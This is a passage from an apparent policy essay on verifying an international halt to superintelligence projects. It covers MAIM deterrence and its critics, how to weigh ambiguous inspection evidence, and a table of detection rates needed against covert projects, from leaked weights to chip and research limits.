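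Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easy enough that any state trying to build superintelligence already risks having its project sabotaged by rivals. A rival has good reason to act, because it would be in danger whether the other state controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments announce the steps by which they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside.

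Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that governments would struggle to judge how close a rival was, and that preventive attacks between nuclear powers could lead to war. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, argued the same year that deterrence needs a clear line and a believable threat, and that MAIM as proposed was too vague about what would trigger an attack. Governments might have only weeks left to act by the time a rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

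Secrecy is a more basic problem for MAIM than any of these, because nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found. The threat is most convincing against a government that openly seizes its own declared data centers, whose locations everyone knows. Against a hidden cluster, MAIM adds a punishment but depends on the same inspectors and spies as a treaty, and they would probably have less access to the country than under a treaty.

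### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Inspectors will rarely have proof of a violation. In 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs from inside the Syrian building. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it about six months after obtaining the photographs. In 2003, the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq largely over weapons programs that no longer existed.

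One alarm isn't enough to establish that a country is cheating. Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance that it is, and their test flags 90 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest countries. One alarm raises the chance of cheating to only 32 percent. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality raises it to 81 percent, and a third to 97 percent. This is a good reason to build several of Baker and colleagues' layers even if one seems adequate. But collecting three separate signs takes time, and a fast project may finish first.

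Governments also disagree about how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither based its number on seismology. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left underground tests legal. Daley expects AI to make such disputes worse, because a country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt and lets opponents of the agreement demand more access.

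Matching the response to the strength of the evidence would help. An innocent country loses little from a surprise visit or a one-day shutdown of its chips, so governments could agree to order these when there is a 32 percent chance of a violation. They could reserve sanctions for stronger evidence and force for near-proof. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. Such an agreement could cut the time needed to confirm a breach and decide on a response from years to weeks, which would help as much as lengthening the rebuild time by the same amount.

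### Which measures fit which starting point

The right measure depends on what a covert project starts with. The table gives the yearly detection chance inspectors would need to have a 90 percent chance of finding a project in time, assuming governments take a year to respond. The ranges are based on the earlier estimates of rebuild time, so they share those estimates' uncertainty.

| Starting point | Main measure | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
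|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Surviving weights | Secure or destroy the weights | Too fast | Too fast | Too fast |
| (b) Former insiders | Keep track of experts | 28% to 68% | 68% at best, or too fast | 98% at best, or too fast |
| (c) Public knowledge | Limit chips | 21% to 54% | 44% to 90% | 90% at best, or too fast |
| (d) Never built before | Limit research as well as chips | 28% or less | 37% or less | 54% or less |

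Every figure is well above the 9 percent a year from the historical cases. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 24 years to reach a 90 percent chance of detecting a project. Even for the slowest projects in the table, a halt therefore needs much better monitoring than the world had for biological weapons or for Iraq in the 1980s.

At (a), no inspection system would be fast enough, so governments have to secure or destroy every copy before the halt begins. This requires keeping the strongest models in a few guarded data centers from the day they finish training, and deciding what to ban before companies publish the weights. If a copy escapes, chip limits still help somewhat by restricting how many instances of the model a group can run.

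Governments can offer the former insiders at (b) other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan paid tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Paying each of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million a year would cost about $5 billion a year, a little over half of what OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2025. Some would refuse the offer, and a government that wanted to cheat could order its own experts to take part, so enforcement against governments has to rely mainly on chip limits.

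Chip limits slow a project at (c), but they also make its site harder to notice. Inspectors could use satellites and power data to look for a stock of 500,000 chips, but they would need chip records and informants to find a stock of 10,000.

At (d), there should be time for several rounds of inspection, diplomacy and even sanctions, if new methods remain rare. Research limits protect that time, but they are the hardest rules to check, since a promising idea may exist only in someone's notebook. A simple method of the kind Byrnes expects would leave almost nothing for satellites or power meters to detect, so governments would have to rely on hearing about it from someone who knew.
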